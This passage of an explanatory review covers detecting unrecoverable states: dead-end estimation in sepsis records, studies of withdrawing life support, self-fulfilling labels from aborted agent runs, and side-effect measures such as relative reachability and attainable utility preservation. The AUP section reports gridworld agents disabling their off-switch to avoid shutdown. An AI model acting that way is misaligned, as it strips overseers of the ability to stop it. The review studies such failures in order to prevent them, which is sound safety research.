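| Hours before the end of the record | Non-survivors, red | Survivors, red | Non-survivors, yellow | Survivors, yellow |
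|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

Red flags on treatments followed a similar pattern. At 24 hours, 12.2% of the treatments given to non-survivors had a red flag, compared with 0.6% of those given to survivors. At 48 hours, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%.

Red flags also lasted longer in patients who died. Among non-survivors, 32.6% had a red flag lasting more than about eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. In their first eight hours, 89.3% of non-survivors had no flag, so most of them did not appear unrecoverable on arrival.

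These results show that the estimates track the risk of death, but they are weaker evidence that the method found dead ends. In theory a dead end has a value of −1, but a state gets a red flag at −0.25, which corresponds to an estimated 25% risk of death. The theoretical definition also depends on the best available treatment, while the flag depends on the median. If 13 of the 25 treatments look dangerous, the state gets a red flag even if the other 12 look safe. Fatemi and colleagues chose the median because estimates for rarely used treatments can be far off, and they warn readers not to treat a red flag as a dead end in the mathematical sense.

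The numbers of patients flagged at 48 hours are also very small. The test set had 282 non-survivors, so the 2.7% flagged is at most seven people, while the 0.2% of survivors flagged could be as many as six. So a red flag two days before the end of a record might have marked a future survivor nearly as often as a patient who would die.

According to the paper's introduction, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. But the flags don't show this, because in a true dead end every treatment has a value of −1 and is flagged, even though none of them makes any difference. At 24 hours, 12.2% of treatments were flagged, close to the 10.6% of states that were flagged, so many of these treatments probably scored badly because the patient was already very ill.

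### The hours around the first flag

Fatemi and colleagues looked for a turning point by aligning patients' records at the first red or yellow flag. They used every test patient with at least 24 hours of records before the flag and 16 hours after it, which left 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors. Before the flag, the two groups had similar estimated values and scores on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. Afterwards, both groups improved slightly, and then the non-survivors' values fell sharply while the survivors continued to recover.

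The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as the doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The networks estimated that at least five of the 25 treatments were clearly safer than the one the doctors chose. The authors conclude that better treatments were available and that the doctors' choices may have led some patients into a dead end.

This is possible, but doctors also give more drugs to patients who are getting worse, which would produce the same pattern. The claim that better treatments were available comes from the networks under test, and nobody gave those treatments to those patients. The groups look similar before the flag partly because the researchers aligned the patients at the moment their estimates crossed the same threshold. The similar SOFA scores are better evidence, but one score can't rule out other differences between the groups. Fatemi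 and colleagues leave cause and effect to later work.

The authors list several other limits. The networks still had to extrapolate to treatments that were rare in the data, and they weren't trained with the newer methods designed for this problem. The authors did not check whether accuracy varied with patients' demographic characteristics. They had no data from a second hospital, and no clinicians reviewed the treatments that the method advised against. They also counted some cases in which care had been withdrawn as deaths, so part of what the networks learned may reflect decisions to stop treatment. They say nobody should use the method on its own to deny a patient treatment.

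The final outcome is also a noisy signal. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite excellent care. In its experiments, a treatment policy rewarded only for survival did worse than one rewarded for stabilising the patient instead. That result concerns choosing treatments, but the noise affects dead-end estimates too. The noise averages out over many similar patients, but there may be only a few with an unusual condition.

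### Looking at the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give earlier warnings. The original method estimates the average total reward after each treatment. Their version, DistDeD, estimates the whole distribution of possible totals and then averages only the worst part of it, which gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.1, for example, the program draws 1,000 values from the learned distribution and averages the lowest 100.

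The average of the worst outcomes can't be higher than the average of all outcomes, so it sets a stricter ceiling on each treatment, and the security guarantee still holds. A smaller α makes the method more cautious. Killian and colleagues also added a training penalty that keeps the network from overestimating treatments missing from the data.

The comparison of DistDeD with the original method used data from 6,188 sepsis patients, of whom 836 died. On average, DistDeD raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier. In Life-Gate, it warned three steps earlier on average, and did so before the agent entered the dead-end zone, which the original method often failed to do. Nobody knows when, or whether, the sepsis patients passed the point of no return, so the 10 hours are not strictly a gain in lead time.

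DistDeD also separated survivors from non-survivors better, raising the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.66 to 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Adding only the training penalty to the original method raised its AUC to 0.77, so most of the gain did not depend on the new way of averaging. When the penalty was too strong, DistDeD did worse than the original method.

The study also retested Dead-end Discovery. With the earlier study's yellow-flag thresholds, the original method never flagged 59% of the patients who died. DistDeD missed far fewer but raised many false alarms. The table is calculated from the share of patients that each version left unflagged.

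| Version | Non-survivors flagged | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 11% | 63% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 64% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 74% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 83% |

At the most cautious setting shown, five out of six flagged patients survived, because even a low risk of death can trigger the flag. The true total reward is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so if the probability of death is p, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes is −p/α, or −1 once p reaches α. Killian and colleagues used a threshold of −0.5. With α = 0.1, a perfectly accurate network would cross it at a 5% risk of death, which is below the 13.5% death rate among all patients in the study. Real networks learn a smoother distribution, but the flag still signals a raised risk of death rather than near certainty.

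Flagging 745 survivors in order to catch 152 of 167 deaths may be acceptable if a flag prompts a doctor to look at the patient again. But if a flag leads someone to conclude that the patient is beyond help, that conclusion is false for all 745 survivors. Killian and colleagues intend the flag as an early warning that gives people time to change the treatment.

The newer records come from the same Boston hospital and cover an overlapping period, and two of the three authors also worked on the original study. The comparison is useful, but it does not provide the external validation that the first study lacked.

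### Treatments that nobody tried

Data from a second hospital would not solve a more basic problem. Calling a state a dead end means claiming that no treatment would have worked, including treatments that doctors rarely gave to such patients, and the records contain little evidence about those treatments.

In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that other researchers built from the same database as the original sepsis study. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only 2,238 combinations of state and treatment occurred often enough in the records for an estimate, so the simulator has to fill in the other 15,587, or 87%.

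The default setting assumes that a rarely used treatment works like the average of the common ones. Under this assumption, 78% of patients survive with randomly chosen treatments. An alternative setting assumes that every rare treatment kills the patient, and survival with random treatments then falls to 1%. Even under the policy estimated from the doctors' choices, survival falls from 78% to 42%. We can't tell from the records which assumption is closer to the truth.

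Alif and colleagues did not test Dead-end Discovery, but it faces the same gap. Its networks estimate the outcomes of treatments missing from the records by extrapolating from similar cases. If they underestimate these treatments, they will flag dead ends that don't exist, and if they overestimate them, they will miss real ones. A patient's survival after a red flag proves that the state was not a dead end, but a death doesn't show whether another treatment would have saved the patient.

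### Steering a language model's text

This gap is easier to fill for generated text, because a researcher can have the model continue the same sentence as many times as needed. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (2023) applied the theory to toxic language. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the bad outcome is a finished passage that a classifier labels toxic.

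Almost no unfinished sentence is certain to become toxic, so the paper relaxes its definition of a dead end. A "β-dead-end" is a text that will become toxic with probability at least β. The model can still choose each token with probability at most 1 + Q_D. If a token would lead to a toxic passage 70% of the time, the model may choose it at most 30% of the time.

In the hospital study, Q_D assumed the best possible treatment at every later step, but this assumption had to change for language models. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, most of which never appear in a given position in the training data, and the network would nearly always rate at least one of them harmless. The researchers therefore estimated the risk if the text continues in the usual way. This estimate is higher than the risk with the best continuation, so the ceilings are stricter than necessary.

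They trained a small model, GPT-2, to estimate these risks and used it to correct larger models without retraining them. On prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text, the correction cut the share of toxic continuations from GPT-2 XL from 61% to 10%. For GPT-3 the share fell from 54% to 5%, although the small model had learned only from text by GPT-2 XL. At the setting that gave these results, the correction also raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text from 17.5 to 21.6. The researchers also warn that too strict a setting can remove every available token, which is the same impasse as in a medical dead end.

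Starting the correction earlier made the output less toxic in one of the paper's examples, which begins with a cab driver yelling as he drives away. Without the correction, GPT-2 XL completed the sentence with a death threat that scored 96% for toxicity. With the correction on from the start, the score was 3%. When the correction began only after the words "I'm going to kill", it still changed the victim to "something", but the score was 44%.

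All these models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on current ones. A later paper, *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), instead calculates the probability of a harmful ending directly for short continuations. It builds a tree of the model's likely continuations up to a fixed length, labels each ending as harmful or harmless, and works backwards, weighting each branch by its probability. The calculation is exact for that tree and needs no second network to estimate the risk. However, it measures what the model is likely to do, so a harmless continuation may still be available when the probability of harm is high.

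A language model normally can't take back a token, and after an unsafe beginning it tends to continue in the same way. To address this, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, let the model undo unsafe text it has already written. The model can then undo the first few words of the cab driver's sentence, provided that it notices the problem before anyone has read or acted on them.

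## What do studies of treatment withdrawal show about giving up too early?

A record of failure is hard to interpret when somebody gave up before the end. Doctors in intensive care often withdraw life-sustaining treatment, which means they stop a therapy such as mechanical ventilation without replacing it and expect the patient to die. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. The decision can spare a patient further suffering, but nobody then finds out what would have happened with treatment.

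*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a 62-year-old man, Hans, who is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw treatment, and he dies. The authors think this can be a highly reasonable decision. But if the prognosis was wrong, the doctors can't learn from the mistake, because Hans would have died after the withdrawal either way.

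The prognosis was a self-fulfilling prophecy because it brought about the outcome it predicted. Hans's death also adds to the hospital's record of deaths among patients with his test results. The next patient with the same results then looks a little more hopeless, so the doctors become more likely to withdraw treatment again.

Statistical models can cause the same loop. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which rules out patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. More of these patients may then die for lack of ECMO, and their deaths seem to confirm the model. If ECMO later improves enough to save such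 patients, the hospital won't notice, because none of them receives it.

### Asking experts about patients who died

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, tried to estimate how many patients might have recovered with continued treatment. They studied 2,391 adults who were still unresponsive after doctors at one centre in Pittsburgh restarted their hearts. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, either brain death or discharge without regaining consciousness.

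The other 1,431 patients died before it was clear whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included them in this group because doctors may have withheld some treatments, such as kidney support. But many of these patients might have died whatever doctors did, so the abstract is misleading when it describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal.

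Thirty-eight international experts reviewed the cases in groups of three or four. After seeing the brain scans and other records, each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | All experts gave this estimate |
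|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The study's headline result is 63.8%, but a case counted towards it if just one expert in the group was optimistic. The median estimate was below 1%, and all the experts estimated at least a 10% chance in only 18 cases.

The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. They had also trained without seeing what happens to such patients when treatment continues, so the self-fulfilling prophecy may have shaped their judgement too. As a check, the authors included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. No expert gave any of these patients a chance of 25% or lower. So the experts could recognise patients who were likely to do well, but this doesn't show that their 1% estimates were accurate.

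Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter came within 37 hours. This timing is also a concern because a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up.

Without the experts' opinions, the true recovery rate could be anywhere from 26% to 86%. The lower figure is the share of patients who had a good outcome when all 1,431 uncertain deaths are counted as failures. The rate rises to 86% if all of those patients are counted as people who could have recovered.

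### Following patients whose treatment continued

A better test is to follow patients whose doctors continued treatment despite a poor prognosis. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 such patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest, and no doctor withdrew their treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, and 68 had died or were living with a more serious disability.

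The researchers looked at four unfavourable markers:

- no reaction of the pupils to light and no blinking when something touches the eye
- a severely abnormal electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity
- no response in the brain to stimulation of a nerve in the arm
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release

In the first two weeks, 16 patients had at least two unfavourable markers at their latest tests, and none of them had a good outcome. At the end of the first week, 15 patients had met the same criterion, and one of them later recovered well.

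Zero out of 16 does not prove that the risk of a mistake is zero. If each such patient had a chance q of a good outcome, the probability of seeing none in n patients would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of q at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

q = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With 16 patients, the limit is 21%, so the German data alone can't rule out that one in five patients with two unfavourable markers would recover well.

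The false-positive rate has a different denominator because it is the share of patients with a good outcome whom the test wrongly marks as hopeless. None of the 33 patients with a good outcome had two unfavourable markers in the second week, so the observed rate is zero, with an upper confidence limit of 11%.

A larger study by Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, reduces the uncertainty. The researchers started with 497 patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment more than 72 hours after a cardiac arrest, drawn from two international trials. They matched these patients with others from South Korean and Italian studies in which withdrawal was rare or absent. Each pair had the same number of unfavourable markers and a similar estimated probability of withdrawal, based on factors such as age and the time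 it took to restart the heart.

No patient with at least two unfavourable markers had a good outcome six months later, even in the studies where treatment continued. The table gives the upper limit for each group of patients whose treatment continued. The last row includes the patients in the two rows above it and those the researchers could not match.

| Patients with at least two unfavourable markers | Good outcomes | Upper 95% limit |
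|---|---|---|
| Goetze and colleagues, second week | 0 of 16 | 21% |
| Lagebrant and colleagues, matched Italian patients | 0 of 69 | 5.2% |
| Lagebrant and colleagues, matched Korean patients | 0 of 133 | 2.7% |
| Lagebrant and colleagues, all Korean and Italian patients | 0 of 413 | 0.9% |

The last limit is just below the 1% that Elmer and colleagues treated as clinically relevant. This is good evidence that two markers together can identify patients who will not regain their independence, at least with the treatment they received. It isn't conclusive, because the doctors and families in the German study knew the test results, and a doctor who expects a poor outcome may treat a patient less intensively without withdrawing treatment.

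Goetze and colleagues also had to leave out 39 patients because their treatment was withdrawn early. These patients' markers were generally as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who did poorly with continued treatment. For example, 48% had no brain response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of the patients with poor outcomes and none of those with good ones. A model trained on the other patients gave 27 of the 30 withdrawal patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. But it gave one 36-year-old only a 20% chance. That patient also had serious illnesses outside the brain, which the researchers think may explain the withdrawal.

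### The harm in uncertain cases

Lagebrant and colleagues got a very different result when they included patients with fewer than two unfavourable markers. Only one of 298 patients did well after withdrawal, compared with 55 of the 298 Korean patients matched to them (18%). In the comparison with Italian patients, none of 166 did well after withdrawal, while 43 of 166 (26%) did well without it.

The paper's abstract presents the 18% and 26% as results for patients with an uncertain prognosis, but the denominators include patients with two or more markers, none of whom had a good outcome. Only 148 of the matched Korean patients and 94 of the Italian ones had fewer than two markers, so the rates of good outcomes among them were 37% and 46%.

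These rates probably exaggerate the harm. The patients in the withdrawal group were still unconscious when their doctors decided to withdraw treatment, typically on the sixth day. The matching did not account for whether the other patients were still unconscious by then, so some of them may already have been waking up. The doctors may also have known about other illnesses that the data did not capture.

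Another comparison in the same paper gives reason for caution. When the researchers matched all eligible patients, including those whose treatment continued in the two trials, 31–32% had a good outcome whether or not the study allowed withdrawal. If withdrawal had prevented many patients from recovering well, we would expect a lower rate where doctors practised it. But differences in care or in the patients could have hidden such an effect.

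Continuing treatment also has a downside, because some patients survive with severe disability. Among matched patients with at least two unfavourable markers, this happened to 15% of the Korean patients and 25% of the Italian ones, while everyone in the withdrawal group died. Families differ on whether they would accept such an outcome. Elmer and colleagues counted being conscious but dependent on others as a good outcome, whereas Lagebrant and colleagues counted it as a poor one. Whether a case was unrecoverable therefore depends partly on which outcomes count as acceptable.

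### Recovery after a brain injury

Researchers have also found signs of premature withdrawal after head injuries. *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) used data from TRACK-TBI, a study of traumatic brain injury at 18 American trauma centres. The researchers matched 80 of 90 patients who died after withdrawal with patients who had a similar estimated probability of withdrawal but stayed on treatment.

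Researchers followed 56 matched patients for six months, during which 31 died. More than 30% of the survivors, or roughly one in seven of the 56, regained at least partial independence. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024), a press release, gives the share of survivors as more than 40%. Among the matched patients with the highest probability of withdrawal, such recoveries appeared only after 12 months.

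The records can't show whether doctors were right to give up on the most severely injured patients, those with an estimated probability of withdrawal above about 70%, because none of them stayed on treatment, leaving nobody to compare them with.

A later study followed patients at one centre for two years. According to UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), more than a third of the patients who were fully dependent after three months had regained at least partial independence after two years. The lead author, Shawn Eagle, says that patients who recover well often don't follow commands until almost two weeks after the injury, while doctors often withdraw treatment within three days. Eagle adds that withdrawal is sometimes the right decision.

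### How doctors guard against early judgements

Under European guidelines from 2025, which *The neurological phoenix* summarises, doctors should wait at least 72 hours after restarting the heart before judging an unconscious patient's prognosis. By then, many of the patients who will recover have woken up. Doctors must also rule out other explanations for the coma, such as sedatives or low blood sugar. Even then, they should predict a poor outcome only if at least two markers agree. The markers include the four that Goetze and colleagues used, as well as prolonged muscle jerking and widespread damage on a brain scan.

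Using two markers helps most when their errors have different causes. If each wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 10% of the patients who would recover, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong for 1% of those patients, but this could rise to 10% if the same problem causes both errors. According to *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, sedatives can distort both the EEG and the eye reflexes. These were the two unfavourable markers in the German patient who later recovered, although Goetze and colleagues do not say that sedatives caused the error.

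That patient had no unfavourable markers left by the second week, so a second round of tests corrected the mistake. Repeated testing also made individual markers more reliable. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first result from the two weeks, the false-positive rate was 18% for eye reflexes and 10% for the EEG. When they used the latest result, the rates fell to 3% and zero.

Because the rule is cautious, it fails to identify most patients who will have poor outcomes. In the second week, only 16 of the 66 German patients who went on to do badly had two unfavourable markers. For patients with an uncertain prognosis, the guidelines recommend further observation and another assessment, so doctors don't have to classify every patient as either recoverable or lost.

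A time-limited trial of treatment sets an end to this waiting period. The doctors and family agree to continue full treatment for, say, a week, and decide in advance which signs would count as improvement. At the end of the week, they review the decision. This prevents them from withdrawing treatment too early or continuing it indefinitely without ever deciding to, but none of the studies above tested whether such trials lead to better decisions.

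Another safeguard is to separate the prediction from the decision. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes a trial in which a doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received assesses the prognosis after 72 hours, but makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Before this assessment, doctors may not stop treatment because they expect a poor outcome, although they may stop it because several organs have failed irreversibly.

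### Self-fulfilling labels in training data

The sepsis data used in Dead-end Discovery have the same problem, because they count some treatment withdrawals as deaths. Fatemi and colleagues say these include cases in which staff disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment.

The method can't separate the decision to stop from the patient's condition, because switching off a ventilator is not one of its 25 treatments. If a patient dies after the ventilator is switched off, the data record only that a patient in a certain state received a certain dose and died, so the network can't learn that continuing ventilation might have led to a different result.

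Fatemi and colleagues include nursing notes for three patients who died, and all three sets mention a move to "comfort measures only", meaning care that no longer aims to keep the patient alive. One patient was on the maximum dose of vasopressors and full ventilator support, but the last note recorded that the acidity of the blood had improved. Eight hours later the family asked for comfort care, and the patient died soon afterwards. In another case, the authors cite the discussion of comfort care as part of the confirmation that dead ends exist. These patients were extremely ill and the judgement may well have been correct, but the notes confirm only that people at the bedside had also lost hope.

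Decisions to withdraw treatment can also depend on things other than the chance of recovery. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in patients* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies of severe brain injury and found that doctors and families consistently withdraw treatment more often from older patients. One of those studies found that age predicted early withdrawal more strongly than injury severity did. A model trained on such records may overestimate how dangerous old age is, because some older patients died after people gave up on them sooner.

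An AI agent that aborts its own runs can produce self-fulfilling labels much faster. Suppose 100 runs reach a state from which the agent would succeed 20% of the time. A detector aborts 90 of them at random, and two of the other ten succeed. If the log counts every aborted run as a failure, the success rate appears to be 2%. More generally, if the true success rate is p and the detector aborts a share w of the runs at random, the logged success rate will be (1 − w)p.

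If the developer retrains the detector on this log, it will estimate almost no chance of success from that state and abort even more runs. Once it aborts all of them, the recorded success rate is zero. The detector then appears perfect, because every run it flagged as unrecoverable failed.

Leaving the aborted runs out of the log would give the right success rate in this example, two in ten or 20%, only because the detector chose at random. A real detector aborts the runs that look worst, so the remaining runs will be unusually promising. Elmer and colleagues raise the same objection to studies that exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn.

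*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes that a medical AI system should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the feedback loop, but it can't reveal how the abandoned cases would have ended. A developer should at least record "aborted" as a separate result. The log in the example would then contain two successes, eight failures and 90 unknown outcomes, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

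### A run can be copied, but a patient can't

When an agent gives up, software developers can often save its state and let copies of the run continue in a test environment. Shen and colleagues did something similar when they restarted a coding agent 32 times from the same step. Developers can also continue a random share of abandoned runs to check how often the detector is wrong. Doctors can't do this with patients, so Elmer and colleagues needed 38 experts to guess at outcomes that a developer could sometimes observe directly.

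Even if all 32 restarts fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 11%. It takes almost 370 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 1%. That many runs may be practical for a short coding task, but not for one that takes an agent all day.

A copy can also be misleading if it omits part of the real environment. A copy of PocketOS's software would not have included Railway's disaster backups, so every continuation could have failed even though the real data was recoverable. Developers cannot easily copy customers who are still placing orders or somebody who has already read an email.

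Waiting also carries different risks for patients and agents. Intensive care can sometimes keep a patient stable for the 72 hours before an assessment, but an agent that keeps working while it waits for more evidence may do further damage. Pausing the agent and saving its state is closer to keeping a patient stable. Unlike withdrawing life support, an unnecessary pause can be undone with little lost, provided that nothing important has changed in the meantime.

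Agents also change faster than patients do. The relationship between brain damage and recovery may stay much the same for years, but a new model can succeed on tasks that its predecessor always failed. A label of "unrecoverable" that was right for the old model may therefore be wrong for the new one. A developer reusing these labels needs to record which model made the attempt, which tools and permissions it had, and how many steps it had left.

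## How can irreversibility be measured before an action is taken?

The methods described so far learn from runs that have already ended, and those records can be misleading if somebody gave up too soon. A measure of irreversibility is meant to estimate, before the agent acts, how much would be permanently lost. Researchers developed the main measures to prevent damage that an agent's reward doesn't account for. For example, a robot may break a vase because the vase is on the shortest route.

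### Counting the states an agent can still reach

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts from the reachability R(x; y), which measures how easily an agent in state x can get to state y. It defines R(x; y) as the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed under the best policy and γ is at most 1. With γ = 1, this is the probability of ever reaching y. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

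One could then check whether the agent can still return to some baseline state. But this check gives the maximum penalty after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. The agent's reward for each step becomes r − βd, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

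Suppose an agent can stand in either of two places in a room with three vases, each intact or broken. That makes 2 × 2³ = 16 states, and with γ = 1 the agent can reach all of them at the start. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach 8 of them, so d is 8/16 = 0.5. If it breaks two at once, it can no longer reach 12, so d is 12/16 = 0.75.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalised for changes that other people make, so in one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests it took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from the belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. In small gridworlds (simulated worlds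 made of squares), relative reachability with this baseline avoided both problems, and the agent also learned not to push a box into a corner. The simple check for a way back failed the box test with every baseline.

These tests are tiny, and the exact calculation requires working out the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical outside gridworlds. They also point out that doing nothing is sometimes a bad baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so the measure doesn't penalise spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if stopping the half-finished database move would send parcels to the wrong houses, an action that also sends them there looks harmless by comparison.

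### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost opportunities through a set of extra goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), estimates how much reward the agent could still earn for each extra goal if it took an action, and compares this with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

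adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Qᵢ is the best expected reward for extra goal i, and λ sets the agent's caution. If the agent could earn 10 on one extra goal and 6 on another after doing nothing, and an action would change these to 4 and 8, the penalty is 6 + 2 = 8. Dividing by 16, the total after doing nothing, gives 0.5. With the default λ of 0.67, about 0.34 is subtracted from the action's reward.

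The rise from 6 to 8 counts against the action just as a fall would. Turner and colleagues chose this to penalise an agent for avoiding shutdown. An agent about to be switched off will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling its off-switch keeps its options open. If only losses counted, it could do this without penalty. In their off-switch test, the version that counted only losses disabled the switch. Relative reachability failed the same test for the same reason.

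AUP passed all five of the paper's gridworld tests, whereas an ordinary learner pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner and bumped into a person. AUP's extra goals were random numbers assigned to states, so nobody had told the agent what to protect, and as few as five goals were enough. But a simpler version of AUP that looked only one step ahead disabled the off-switch, because the effect of doing so appeared two steps later.

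If λ is too low, the agent causes damage, and if it is above 1, the agent never finishes these tasks, because reaching the goal ends the run and so gives up every extra goal at once. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows scores other than Q-values, which would help with agents whose Q-values nobody can calculate.

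### Learning which events come in a fixed order

Both measures need a good model of what the agent could do next. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to estimate reversibility from ordinary experience instead. If one event always comes before another, the step between them is probably irreversible. If both orders are about equally likely, the agent can probably move back and forth between them.

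Let ψ(x, y) be the probability that state x comes before state y in a run that contains both. A network learns to predict this from pairs of states drawn at random from past runs. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the recordings contain their order. The estimated reversibility of action a in state s is the average of ψ(s′, s) over the states s′ that the action can lead to.

If a sample contains 100 pairs showing the same glass intact and broken, and the intact glass always comes first, the estimated reversibility of dropping the glass is 0. If an open door comes before a closed door in 48 of 100 pairs, the estimate for opening the door is 0.48.

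Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the estimate is at least half the probability that the agent later returns to state s. So an estimate of 0.02 means the agent returns at most 4% of the time. High estimates come with no such guarantee, so a value near 0.5 doesn't prove the agent can get back.

A low estimate of reversibility can also reflect habit. If a coding agent always deletes its temporary files at the end of a task and never recreates them, the deletion looks irreversible even if the agent could recreate them. The theorem covers only the agent's behaviour under the policy that produced the runs, so it doesn't show whether the agent could recover by acting differently.

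Two agents use this estimate. One loses reward for actions that seem irreversible, and the other rejects any action whose estimate falls below a threshold and chooses again. In simple synthetic tasks, the method produced policies that never failed and had no side effects, even without access to the reward. The tests also included Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them.

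*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the estimator for using a single threshold for every situation and a fixed time window, which can miss a way back that takes many steps. It proposes an estimate based on whether the agent actually returns within K steps, a limit the developer chooses. This makes the time limit explicit, but the estimate still misses any way back that the agent never tries.

### Teaching a robot to recognise that it is stuck

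*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as irreversible if the agent can't return to its starting conditions without help, such as after a robot arm pushes an object off the table. The method uses a few labels from a person to identify these states.

Once the robot is stuck, it stays stuck until somebody intervenes, so the person labelling a run only has to find the first stuck state. They check the middle of the run, then search the second half in the same way if the robot was still free at that point, or the first half if it was already stuck. A run of 1,000 steps takes about 10 labels instead of 1,000.

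A classifier learns from these labels and requests a reset when its estimate that the state is reversible falls below 0.5. During training, the robot also receives a reward slightly below the task's minimum for every step in a stuck state. *When to Ask for Help* reports results in four simulated tasks:

| Task | How the agent gets stuck | Labels used | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze | Falls into a trench | 3,260 | Fixed schedule |
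| Moving a mug | Drops it outside a boundary | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Drops it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | Lands on its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Methods that need a label for every step used 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million in the running task. In that task, the agent with the classifier needed about as many resets as a version with perfect information about whether it was stuck.

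In the maze, the classifier correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as stuck, including areas that the agent could leave. Xie and colleagues see this as an advantage, because those areas were irrelevant to the task and avoiding them reduced exploration. But an agent that used the same classifier to judge whether a task was lost would often declare it lost when the agent could still recover.

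Learning in the maze was much more efficient when the agent moved at random after the classifier flagged a state, because this produced more varied examples of stuck states. This is similar to continuing some abandoned runs to find out what would have happened.

Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward the policy can lose because of the classifier's errors. If the classifier's estimates are off by at most δ, the loss is at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)², where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step, ε is the extra penalty for being stuck, and γ here discounts future rewards. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a very small ε, the bound is about 200. The best possible policy could earn only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing even when the estimates are off by at most one percentage point.

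### Classifying the actions of language-model agents

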